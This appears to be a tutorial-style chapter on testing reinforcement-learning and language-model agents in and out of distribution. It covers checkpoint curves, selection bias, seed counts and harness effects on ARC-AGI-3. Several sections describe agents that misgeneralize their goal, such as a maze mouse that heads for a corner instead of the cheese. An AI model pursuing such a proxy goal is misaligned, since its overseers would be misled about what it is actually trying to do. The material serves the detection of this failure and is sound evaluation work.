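2. Before training, set aside one fixed set of unseen ID levels and one of OOD levels, matched in pairs where possible. Use the same levels for every checkpoint.
3. Freeze the weights. Some programs also keep running averages to rescale the agent's observations, and these must stop updating too.
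4. Use one rule for choosing actions in both settings, and one step limit.
5. Test each checkpoint on a sample of its training levels as well.
6. Plot the scores against the number of training steps.
7. Store the outcome of every episode and its return under both the true goal and the suspected proxy.

If each checkpoint is tested on 500 fresh levels, a success rate near 0.5 would vary by about 2 percentage points from one checkpoint to the next just because the levels differ. Testing every checkpoint on the same levels removes much of this variation, but the whole curve may still be slightly too high or too low if those levels happen to be easy or hard.

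The rule for choosing actions can affect scores in the two settings differently. A policy might give "left" a probability of 0.51 and "right" 0.49 in one square, and the reverse in the square to its left. An agent that always takes the most probable move can step back and forth between these squares until time runs out, while an agent that samples its moves from these probabilities will soon escape. Near-ties are probably more common in unfamiliar mazes, so always taking the most probable move may lower the OOD score more than the ID score. Running both rules on a few checkpoints would show how much this matters.

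Steps are a better horizontal axis than episodes because equal numbers of episodes can represent very different amounts of experience. A mouse that finishes each episode in 15 steps completes more than eight episodes in the 128 steps that another mouse takes to time out once.

Scores can also jump between neighbouring checkpoints. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) evaluated 501 checkpoints per training run. Over the last 20 checkpoints, a typical run's return had a standard deviation of 5.1 to 21.0 points for agents trained with versions of DQN, a standard algorithm, and at most 0.6 for the paper's own method. The paper therefore scores each run by the end of a smoothed curve. Testers comparing ID and OOD curves should smooth both by the same amount, and plot normalized scores if the best possible returns differ between the two settings.

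### What the common shapes can mean

If both curves rise, the agent may be learning a skill that works in both settings, or it may be succeeding by accident more often. For example, a CoinRun agent may run into more coins just because it survives longer. To tell which, the tester can make the coin invisible, measure the accidental success rate at each checkpoint, and see whether the success rate with a visible coin rises faster than the accidental rate. A constant gap between two rising curves may only mean that the OOD levels are harder.

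If the ID curve rises while the OOD curve stays flat, the agent may have learned something that only works in distribution. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a planning agent that learned its training tasks well but did not reach a satisfactory OOD score. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports a similar result for small language models trained to answer questions about what other people believe. The models improved greatly in distribution, but on a test from another source they scored between 56.9 and 61.8 percent, depending on the training data, compared with 59.2 percent before training.

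A flat OOD curve can have other causes. The score may be stuck at a limit because most OOD levels are unsolvable or hide information the agent needs. Gains on some levels may also cancel out losses on others, which the tester can check by plotting groups of levels separately. Or the curve may rise after the plot ends, as in the gridworld where much longer training gradually replaced dish-seeking with cheese-seeking.

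An OOD curve that rises and then falls suggests that the agent first learned general skills, such as not walking into walls, and then habits that suit only the training levels. A wrong goal can produce the same shape. Early in training the mouse wanders and sometimes finds the cheese by accident, but later it goes straight to the corner and stays there. The policy may also have become less random and so get stuck more often.

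Ordinary memorisation can also produce this shape, so the tester needs the curve for training levels too. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a driving model whose score on training scenes kept rising during training after its score on held-out scenes had peaked and begun to fall. The paper attributes this to overfitting. If the held-out scenes came from the same source as the training scenes, as seems likely, this is a gap between training and ID scores, not an effect of a changed environment.

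Sometimes the ID curves of several training runs agree closely while their OOD curves scatter. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* shows how widely OOD behaviour can vary. The researchers trained 100 agents on a simplified version of the maze experiment with the yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the training levels. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 levels, each with two objects to choose from. Most agents remained capable and preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

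This seems to happen because the network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent could learn to find the yellow line through either channel and earn the same reward in training. In a repeat of the experiment with black backgrounds, agents split roughly evenly between a red and a green line. Their choice in that test accounted for a little over half of the variation in how strongly they preferred the gem to the red line (R² = 0.56), so the channels are probably only part of the explanation.

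Before interpreting such scatter, the tester should calculate how much of it chance would produce. If every agent had a true success rate of 0.5, the standard deviation of scores across agents would be 0.05 with 100 episodes per agent and about 0.016 with 1,000. The preferences in the colour study varied far more than that.

A wrong goal is difficult to detect from the ID curve alone. As in the earlier example, a corner-seeking mouse loses only about 0.01 in mean return if 1 percent of the levels are distinguishing. With 500 ID levels, a success rate of 0.98 has a standard error of about 0.006, so the ID curves of a corner-seeking mouse and a cheese-seeking mouse would be hard to tell apart.

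### Adding curves for the proxy and for timeouts

Suppose three mice have the same ID curve, and each one's OOD success falls from 35 percent after 50 million steps to 20 percent after 200 million. The mazes also contain a cat that ends the episode if it catches the mouse. The table gives invented OOD results, in percent, at both checkpoints.

| | Found cheese | Visited corner | Timed out | Caught by cat |
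|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse A | 35 → 20 | 40 → 75 | 45 → 75 | 20 → 5 |
| Mouse B | 35 → 20 | 15 → 10 | 45 → 75 | 20 → 5 |
| Mouse C | 35 → 20 | 15 → 10 | 45 → 20 | 20 → 60 |

Mouse A has become better at avoiding the cat and visits the corner much more often, so it is probably pursuing the corner more competently. Mouse B also avoids the cat but rarely reaches the corner. It may be stuck, or it may be pursuing a goal that the tester hasn't thought of. Its recorded routes should help to show which. Mouse C gets caught more and more often, which suggests a capability failure.

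The proxy curve separates mouse A from mouse B, and the timeout curve separates mouse B from mouse C. In a maze without a cat or any other way to die, every failure is a timeout, so the timeout curve is the success curve upside down and adds no information. If the cheese is always in the corner on ID levels, the proxy curve adds no information there either.

Mean episode length can substitute for a timeout curve, but it is less reliable. Researchers in the colour study used it to measure capability because a trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object and a random agent took 96. They note that an agent can be fully capable on more than half of the levels and get stuck on the rest, with a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4. With their limit of 500 steps, an agent that times out on about 40 percent of levels would have those figures, and a timeout curve would show that percentage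 directly.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A tester with 20 checkpoints may be tempted to report the one with the best OOD score. Suppose all 20 have a true OOD success rate of 0.50 and the tester runs 100 separate episodes for each. Every measured score then has a standard error of 0.05. The largest of 20 independent normal errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the best checkpoint will show about

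0.50 + 1.87 × 0.05 = 0.59

Testing each of the 20 checkpoints on 1,000 episodes reduces the best score to 0.53. Using the same levels for every checkpoint also lowers it, because the checkpoints then share part of their error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best score among 20 checkpoints tested on 100 episodes each is about 0.57.

Retesting the chosen checkpoint on fresh OOD levels would remove this bias but leave another. Suppose that half of the checkpoints succeed on 70 percent of OOD levels and half on 30 percent, while all of them score 0.98 in distribution. A tester who chose by OOD score would pick a checkpoint with 70 percent success, and fresh levels would confirm that figure. But a designer who did not know about the change in advance would have no reason to prefer that checkpoint and would get 50 percent on average. The 70 percent is accurate for that checkpoint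 but overestimates how well the training method copes with an unforeseen change.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) made this problem prominent in research on image classifiers. In this research, classifiers train on several kinds of images, called domains, and are tested on a new one. Many papers did not state how the researchers chose between versions of a model, so they might have used test data to choose. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine training methods on seven datasets, tried 20 random settings of each method, and chose between the settings in three ways. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

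Colored MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits in which the relation between colour and correct label changes between domains. The table shows the average accuracy on it, in percent, for ordinary training (ERM) and for a method designed to ignore such unstable relations (IRM).

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 |
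| Each training domain left out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM looks almost 12 points better than ordinary training if the researcher chooses hyperparameters using test-domain images, but no better if they use held-out training images. Across all the datasets, selecting with test-domain images raised accuracy by about 2 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that every method come with a rule for choosing a model and that researchers label results that relied on the test domain. In their own test-domain runs, they allowed only 20 evaluations on that domain per method and considered only the final checkpoint of each run.

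The same problem affects reinforcement learning. Agarwal and colleagues found that the published scores for CURL, an Atari algorithm, were the best of ten evaluations during training. The published figures had suggested that CURL was better than an older algorithm, DER, but when they scored DER the same way, it far exceeded CURL's published result. Their comparison at the end of training also strongly favoured DER.

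*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) recalculated its results for language models trained by reinforcement learning under several rules for choosing a checkpoint. Picking each model's best checkpoint, instead of taking every model at the same point in training, raised the standard methods' scores by 1.98 points on average and those of the paper's own method by 1.71. Because the standard methods gained more, this choice did not create the new method's advantage, but readers could not have known that without the recalculation.

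A fair rule for selecting checkpoints uses only data that the designer would have before the change. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), for example, selects checkpoints on validation tasks from its training pool and keeps the final benchmark for reporting. ID selection may be a poor guide to OOD performance, a concern that *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) raises even though it adopts the method. If 15 checkpoints all score about 0.98 in distribution, those scores are little help in choosing between them.

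An alternative is a separate OOD validation set that differs from the final test. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) sets aside one environment for choosing models and, in some experiments, gives it a misleading correlation of intermediate strength. A maze version could put the cheese in the corner in half of the validation levels and anywhere in the test levels. The tester should report that this method uses some knowledge of the coming change. Splitting the OOD levels into two parts is a weaker method. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) splits its test set this way, using 30 percent to choose checkpoints and 70 percent to report their scores. The split removes the bias from choosing checkpoints with lucky scores, but if the test set is OOD, the chosen checkpoint still benefits from advance knowledge of the change.

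Elaborate checkpoint selection may not be worth the effort. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies language models trained on worked mathematics examples, left it unclear whether choosing a checkpoint with validation data was better than keeping the last one. However, *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) ranks checkpoints by their rewards on the training examples about which the model was most uncertain, and reports results at least as good as those from validation data. For a paired test, a sensible default is to fix the final training step in advance, report the agent at that step, and show the full curves beside it.

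### How many trained agents do the curves describe?

Running 10,000 episodes with one agent gives a precise score for that agent, but says almost nothing about what the same training would produce with another seed. If the tester wants to draw a conclusion about a training method, the training seed is the unit of replication. With n agents and m separately drawn test episodes for each, the standard error of the mean score is

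√(σ_s²/n + σ_e²/(nm))

where σ_s is the standard deviation of true scores across agents and σ_e is the standard deviation across one agent's episodes. Suppose σ_s is 0.15 and σ_e is 0.5. One agent with 10,000 episodes gives a standard error of 0.15. Ten agents with 100 episodes each give 0.05, with a tenth as many episodes.

Each error bar should therefore be reported with a statement of what varied. *Credit Where It Matters* repeats its evaluation three times and states that the resulting standard deviation describes one fixed checkpoint. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reporting a single training seed an anecdote rather than an evaluation.

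The number of seeds needed grows quickly as the difference of interest shrinks. To detect a true difference Δ between two training methods with 80 percent probability, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each method needs about

n = 15.7 (σ_s/Δ)²

training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 0.05 between seeds and calculated that a 5-point difference needs 16 seeds per method, a 3-point difference 44 and a 2-point difference 99. OOD scores that scatter more need more seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.15, even a 10-point difference would take 36.

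Measuring the ID/OOD gap of one training method takes fewer runs, because each agent takes both tests and the tester can analyze the per-agent gaps directly. If these gaps have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 18 agents are enough to detect a mean gap of 10 points. Giving two training methods the same seeds is a less dependable way to pair their runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained one algorithm twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because GPU calculations are not exactly repeatable.

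With few seeds, even the size of the error bar is uncertain. *CRAX* (2026) trained agents with 20 seeds in each of eight simulated tasks and recalculated the 95 percent interval using fewer seeds. The interval's half-width averaged about 90 percent of the mean score with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. In two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

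### Intervals, averages and unusual agents

The bootstrap is a common way to calculate an interval. The tester draws n agents at random from the n trained agents, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean gap. The tester repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of these mean gaps. Each draw must keep an agent's ID and OOD scores together. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default, but notes that an interval based on Student's t-distribution can be more precise when the scores meet its assumptions.

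Agarwal and colleagues tested bootstrap confidence intervals by training one algorithm, DER, 200 times on each of 26 Atari games. For an average over all the games, a bootstrap that resamples runs separately within each game worked well with about ten runs. For a single game, the ordinary bootstrap needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games its intervals were too narrow even with 30. Most paired tests use one environment, so the single-game result applies to them.

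Agarwal and colleagues also recommend replacing the mean or median with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and usually more precise than the median. In an OOD test, however, the outliers may be the most important result. Suppose eight of ten agents find the cheese in 90 percent of OOD levels, while the other two go to the corner and find it in 10 percent. The mean is 74 percent, a success rate that none of the agents has. The interquartile mean is 90 percent because it excludes the two agents with the wrong goal.

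Plotting one thin line per seed is better for this purpose. The performance profile, which Agarwal and colleagues also recommend, works too because it shows the share of runs that score above each value. In the example, the profile would stay at 80 percent from 0.10 up to 0.90, so a reader could see both groups.

If the agents fall into two clear groups, the tester can report the proportion in each, with an interval. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* does this for 50 training seeds with the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions. When all 50 agents succeed, the 95 percent interval for the success rate of new agents runs from 92.9 to 100 percent. When five out of five succeed, it runs from 57 to 100 percent. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, one method avoided a common failure in all three initial runs but in only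 six of eight when the researchers expanded the test. A method that works three quarters of the time has a 42 percent chance of succeeding in three runs out of three.

Testing many changes also raises the risk of false alarms. If a tester makes seven independent changes that have no effect and checks each at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one appears to have an effect is 30 percent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for this, for example by dividing the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons.

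### Performance under a growing shift

Checkpoint curves stop when training ends, but conditions may keep changing after that. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues propose following trained agents over many episodes and analysing their returns as a time series (*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, 2024).

Their opening example has three imaginary agents, each with an average return of 10, in an environment that moves further from the training conditions over time. Agent 1's return stays the same, agent 2's declines slowly, and agent 3's starts highest but declines so fast that it ends lowest. The equal averages depend on when the test stops. A shorter test would have ranked agent 3 first, but it is the worst choice if the change continues.

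For a change that the tester controls, Fujimoto and colleagues use a method called difference-in-differences. The agent runs normally for the first half of the test and meets the change in the second half, and a control run with the same random numbers never meets it. The estimated effect is

(changed run after − changed run before) − (control after − control before)

In a deterministic simulator, the two runs are identical before the change, so the terms for that period cancel. The effect is then the difference between the two runs after the change, as in a test of paired levels.

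The researchers tested this on nine Atari games with pretrained agents from two algorithms, A2C and PPO. The agents played 100 games, and from the 50th game onwards the researchers altered the image with an attack that shifts pixels in the direction most likely to mislead the network. Stronger attacks generally lowered scores more. After the attack began, PPO agents generally did as badly as A2C agents or worse. In Asteroids and Road Runner, the A2C agents' cumulative returns did not fall.

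In another test, attacks came at random times, as they might after deployment. PPO was clearly better in Pong. In the other games, its forecast returns were higher than A2C's, but the two ranges of uncertainty overlapped. Fujimoto and colleagues nevertheless concluded that A2C tended to be more robust. Both findings can be true because PPO scored higher than A2C without attacks, so it could lose more and still score higher. The ten random seeds varied only the test, because the agents were already trained. The result therefore applies only to these agents, and new training runs could reverse it.

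They also tested five PPO agents that jointly managed the energy use of simulated buildings. Replacing one or two of them with agents from a separately trained group made little difference, but replacing three sharply lowered performance. Replacing just one with an untrained agent lowered it even more. Each group came from a single training seed, so performance may collapse at a different point in other groups.

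When the tester can't control the change, Fujimoto and colleagues recommend forecasting the next 100 episodes from the trend so far. Their default method assumes that the trend fades by a constant factor φ in each episode. The forecast h episodes ahead is

current level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × current slope

They draw a 99 percent prediction interval around each agent's forecast and count one agent as significantly better only if its forecast is higher and the intervals do not overlap.

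The fading trend fits the paper's opening example poorly. With φ = 0.9, the sum in brackets can never exceed 9. If an agent's return is falling by 0.1 per episode, its forecast would level off 0.9 below its current return, even if the environment keeps changing and the return keeps falling. The forecast would therefore be too optimistic about an agent like agent 3. If the tester can reproduce the change in a simulator, it is safer to test the agent under several larger changes and plot its score against the size of the change.

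## How do these methods apply to agents built on language models?

A language model can control an agent when a program translates the environment into text. At each turn the program describes the situation, and the model replies with an action, usually after some written reasoning. The program carries out the action and returns the result. Developers can train the model by reinforcement learning on complete episodes, as they would train the mouse.

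The mouse's network starts with random weights, so a tester can list every maze it has learned from. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text before its first episode, and outsiders seldom know what that text contains. It may include the test environment's rules, its code or worked solutions, so a tester can't establish that an environment is new to the model. For a language model, "out of distribution" can therefore only mean that the environment differs from those in the reinforcement learning stage.

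### What the model could already do

Because the model starts with some skill in both settings, the tester also has to run both tests on the model as it was just before reinforcement learning. The gap after training then splits into two parts:

final gap = starting gap + (ID gain − OOD gain)

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters. Its agents were built on Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, and acted in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They trained on four types of task: placing an object, examining one under a light, cleaning one before placing it, and heating one before placing it. The two out-of-distribution types were cooling an object before placing it and placing two objects. The table shows success rates in percent.

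| Task type | Prompting only | Standard RL | Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 91.9 | 95.5 | 97.7 |
| Examine | 52.9 | 83.0 | 100.0 |
| Clean | 48.4 | 67.9 | 90.2 |
| Heat | 44.8 | 86.6 | 89.5 |
| Cool (OOD) | 42.8 | 58.1 | 81.0 |
| Place two (OOD) | 21.2 | 36.0 | 50.2 |

After standard training, the agent did 28.5 points worse at cooling than at heating. The untrained model's scores on the two tasks differed by only 2.0 points, so nearly all of the final gap arose because training helped more with heating. The trained agent had a much larger gap, 59.5 points, between placing one object and placing two, but that gap was 70.7 points before training, so training did not create it. Training may not have done much to close it either, because the model could gain at most 8.1 points on placing one object. A tester who looked only at the trained agent would have wrongly attributed this larger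 gap to training.

The last column comes from a method that trains the agent over up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a reflection that it can read during the next one. Discounted reward from later attempts also counts towards earlier ones, so the agent can benefit from exploring first. An agent trained this way gained 38.2 points on cooling, compared with 15.3 for standard training.

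Heating and cooling nearly form a pair that differs in one factor. Jiang and colleagues also came closer to varying a single factor by adding boxes to Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and mines to MineSweeper. Both agents did worse as the number of boxes or mines rose, which greater difficulty alone could explain. The meta-RL agent stayed ahead throughout, by about 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in MineSweeper at the hardest settings.

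### New tasks and new environments

All of these tests kept the agent's commands and the form of its observations the same. A harder kind of OOD test moves the agent to an environment where those differ too. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied both kinds, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in ALFWorld and four other environments. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent must find a product that fits a description. In SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine, in TextCraft it makes items from the game Minecraft, and in BabyAI it moves around a gridworld described in words.

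Within one environment, training carried over well from easy tasks to hard ones. The researchers classified tasks by how often the untrained 7B model succeeded. Training that model on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

Each model was trained in one environment at a time and tested in all five. Scores in the training environment rose by an average of 50.7 points for the 3B model and 41.5 for the 7B model. In the other four environments, the average gains were 3.32 and 3.44 points, but some individual scores rose or fell much more. Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07, probably because both tasks need good search queries. Training in BabyAI lowered it from 28.59 to 10.25.

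Xi and colleagues attribute the fall to a difference in the interface. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step and WebShop does not, so the agent may have learned to depend on the list. This explanation is incomplete at best, because the 3B model also trained in BabyAI and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36.

Each score averages eight attempts per task, which does not show how much the results of a second training run would differ. In three other runs from the study, the 7B model trained in BabyAI after first training in another environment, and the BabyAI stage lowered its WebShop score each time. The score fell from 38.30 to 23.00 when the first environment was TextCraft, from 34.31 to 25.68 when it was ALFWorld, and from 47.07 to 44.36 when it was SearchQA. The harm at this model size is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run, though its cause is still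 unknown.

According to the researchers' list of properties, BabyAI and WebShop differ in whether they supply valid actions, require knowledge of the world and present structured observations. Their goals and commands also differ. An experimenter could test the proposed cause by training one agent in BabyAI with the list of valid actions and another without it, then running both in WebShop.

### Which training environments preserve other skills?

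In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of a training environment that predict success in other environments. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four environments (WebShop, Sokoban, ALFWorld or SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory) and tested it in the other three. They ran every experiment with three seeds and averaged the last four checkpoints of each run.

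The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, which is a problem for their training algorithm, GRPO. It makes several attempts at each task and scores each attempt by

(return − group mean) / group standard deviation

If every attempt earns the same return, none is better than the mean and the agent learns nothing from the task. With groups of eight and a 1 percent success rate, only about 8 percent of groups would contain a success. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting models. The first was trained with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The second also learned from expert examples in SciWorld and from the first model's episodes in ALFWorld and WebShop.

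The table gives the results for the second starting model as percentages of tasks solved. The third column shows the average number of steps per episode.

| Trained in | Characters per state | Episode length | ID gain | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 60.6 | | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
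| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 28.7 | 17.0 | | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 34.0 | | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 20.2 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | |

All 12 out-of-distribution scores are lower than the starting model's. On average, scores fell most after training in ALFWorld (6.7 points) and least after training in SciWorld (2.2). Liu and colleagues conclude that training preserves other skills better in environments whose states contain more information, measured in characters, and which require more planning, measured by episode length. Realism mattered little, since training on an abstract puzzle lowered scores less than training in a simulated household.

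With only four environments, many other properties could fit the same ranking, and the researchers call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive. Their measure of planning, episode length, also depends heavily on how often the agent fails, because they counted each failed episode as 50 steps, the limit, although the number of steps it would have needed is unknown. If the starting model's success rates in the table also apply to the episodes they measured, failures contribute about 43 steps to Sokoban's average of 44.0, and its successful episodes average only about 7. The four environments rank in the same order by episode length as by the starting model's failure rate.

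The agent that improved most in training lost most elsewhere, so the size of the ID gain might also explain the losses. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long. Its ID gain rose to 68.4 points, more than the ALFWorld agent's, but its average loss was still only 4.7 points.

Their best evidence comes from an experiment that changed one factor in training. They added irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training episodes, such as extra household objects in ALFWorld or advertisements in WebShop, and did not change the goals, actions or rewards. Across both starting models, 11 of 15 OOD scores rose, three fell and one stayed the same. For example, the WebShop agent's score in ALFWorld rose from 17.0 to 25.8. Most scores remained below the starting model's, so the extra text mainly reduced the OOD performance lost in training. Distracting text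 can help, but the agents may have benefited from learning to ignore distractions rather than from richer information.

Liu and colleagues also trained agents to act without written reasoning. With the first starting model, the ALFWorld agent's ID success rose from 73.0 to 77.0 percent, while its success in WebShop fell from 15.2 to 0.8 percent, a drop that could not be predicted from the ID score. However, the researchers tested these agents without reasoning and the starting model with it, so part of the drop may come from the change in test conditions rather than from training.

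### When two studies disagree

Both studies trained agents in ALFWorld and tested them in WebShop, with opposite results. The 7B model studied by Xi and colleagues improved from 28.59 to 34.31, while Liu and colleagues' second starting model fell from 38.3 to 30.5. The studies differ in their models, training settings and baselines. Xi and colleagues started from models they had not trained as agents. Such a model may gain in several environments at once just by learning to write its replies in the required format. Liu and colleagues' starting models had already had some practice in WebShop, so they had less to learn about the format and could lose some of the skill they had gained there. Counting invalid actions before and after training would help test this explanation.

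The earlier training also makes it harder to tell which environments are "unseen". For the second starting model, only Sokoban was absent from every known stage of agent training. After further training in WebShop, its Sokoban score fell from 14.1 to 9.0, while the first starting model's barely changed (12.5 to 12.8). In ALFWorld, which was part of the second model's earlier training, its score fell less than the first model's. A report should list every known training stage and identify those that included the test environment.

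The three studies use "OOD" for quite different changes. Jiang and colleagues use it for an unfamiliar type of household task. Liu and colleagues use it only for a different environment, and their in-distribution test for ALFWorld uses the part of the dataset originally labeled out-of-domain.

| | Xi and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD change | Another environment | Another environment | Another task type in ALFWorld |
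| What differs | Goals, actions, observations and feedback | Goals, actions and observations | Mainly the task |
| Starting point | Untrained agent | Agent with some prior training | Prompted model |

### Turns, tokens and attempts

A language agent can run out of turns, as the mouse runs out of steps, but it can also run out of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Each reply has a token limit, and so does the context, which is all the text the model can process at once. If a reply reaches its limit before the agent names an action, the agent may waste the turn. If the text of an episode exceeds the context limit, the program has to remove or shorten earlier text, and the agent may lose the record of what it has tried.

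Xi and colleagues allowed 5 turns in SearchQA during training, 10 in WebShop and BabyAI, 15 in TextCraft and 30 in ALFWorld, but 20 in every environment during testing. This treats all agents alike within a test environment, but gives an agent trained in SearchQA four times as many turns as it had in training. For the 7B model, ALFWorld scores after training elsewhere rise with the training limit: 16.75 with 5 turns, 24.13 and 28.13 with 10, and 31.50 with 15. Agents trained with fewer turns might have learned to finish early, which could contribute to this pattern. However, the 3B model's scores do not show the pattern, and the environments differ in many other ways, so testing this explanation would require retraining the agents with equal limits.

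During training, Liu and colleagues allowed up to 50 steps in ALFWorld and SciWorld and 15 in WebShop and Sokoban. Replies could have up to 512 tokens in ALFWorld and Sokoban and 1,024 in SciWorld and WebShop. The agent also saw only part of its history. In one of their WebShop examples, it has taken 14 steps, but the prompt contains only its last two observations and actions. If an agent returns to a product it has already rejected, the prompt may no longer contain any record of that product.

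Another limit, the number of attempts, can reverse a ranking. In MineSweeper, Jiang and colleagues' best standard agent solved 52.0 percent of tasks in one attempt and 55.1 percent within three, while the meta-RL agent solved 44.1 percent in one attempt and 74.4 percent within three. The ranking also reversed in WebShop, where the standard agent went from 73.4 percent after one attempt to 75.2 percent after three, and the meta-RL agent went from 67.8 to 89.1 percent. The content of the agent's memory also mattered. In MineSweeper, the meta-RL method reached 80.5 percent when the agent could read only its reflections on earlier attempts, and 74.4 percent when it could also read the full record.

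In a paired test, the tester should keep the limits on turns, reply length, context and attempts the same in both environments, and log which limit ended each failed episode.

### The interface as a changed factor

Two tests can present the same task to the same model through different interfaces, and the interface can affect how well the model learns. Llama made no meaningful progress when trained on Sokoban puzzles shown as a matrix of symbols, the format earlier researchers had used. It learned when Liu and colleagues listed the coordinates of each wall, box and target instead.

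A larger example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which the agent must work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses long conversations so that the model can continue.

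The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so they differ in more than the harness. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The Provider Adapter adds 80.5 points over the Standard harness at low reasoning effort and 35.9 at maximum effort. More effort raises scores substantially with the Standard harness but barely changes them with the Provider Adapter, where they are already close to the ceiling. A tester who tried only one harness would reach the wrong general conclusion about the value of more reasoning.

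OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI changed both settings together, so we can't tell from these scores how much each contributed. OpenAI also has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra later gave a result in the same direction.

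There is a reasonable case for each harness. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with retained reasoning, so a harness that discards it is unfamiliar to the model and gives it less information. A low score may then be due more to the interface than to the games. ARC Prize argues that a shared, minimal interface allows comparisons between companies, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels.

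Reports of an agent's score can easily omit which harness produced it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent. A test of generalization should use the same harness in distribution (ID) and out of distribution (OOD). If the tester suspects that the harness affects the result, running both sets of levels with both harnesses will show whether the ID/OOD gap depends on it.

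### How ARC-AGI-3 limits and scores actions

The benchmark counts only actions that affect the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* excludes reasoning steps and tool calls, so an agent can think for as long as its other limits allow without lowering its score. Restarting a level does count as an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes. If the median person who completes a level needs h actions and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

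(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent. Later levels have more weight, and an agent cannot get full marks for a game without completing every level.

To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), calls the effect on scores negligible, since the squared formula would give such a level at most 4 percent. That may be true for most agents, but the effect can be large because levels come in a fixed order and an agent stopped on one cannot reach the next. Suppose a game has five levels, with weights from 1 to 5, and an agent matches the human count on all of them except the second, where it needs six times as many actions. It would score 87 percent without the cut-off but only 7 percent with it, because it would complete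 only the first level.

Time limits can differ too. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) separates systems that had nine hours to play from systems with no time limit.

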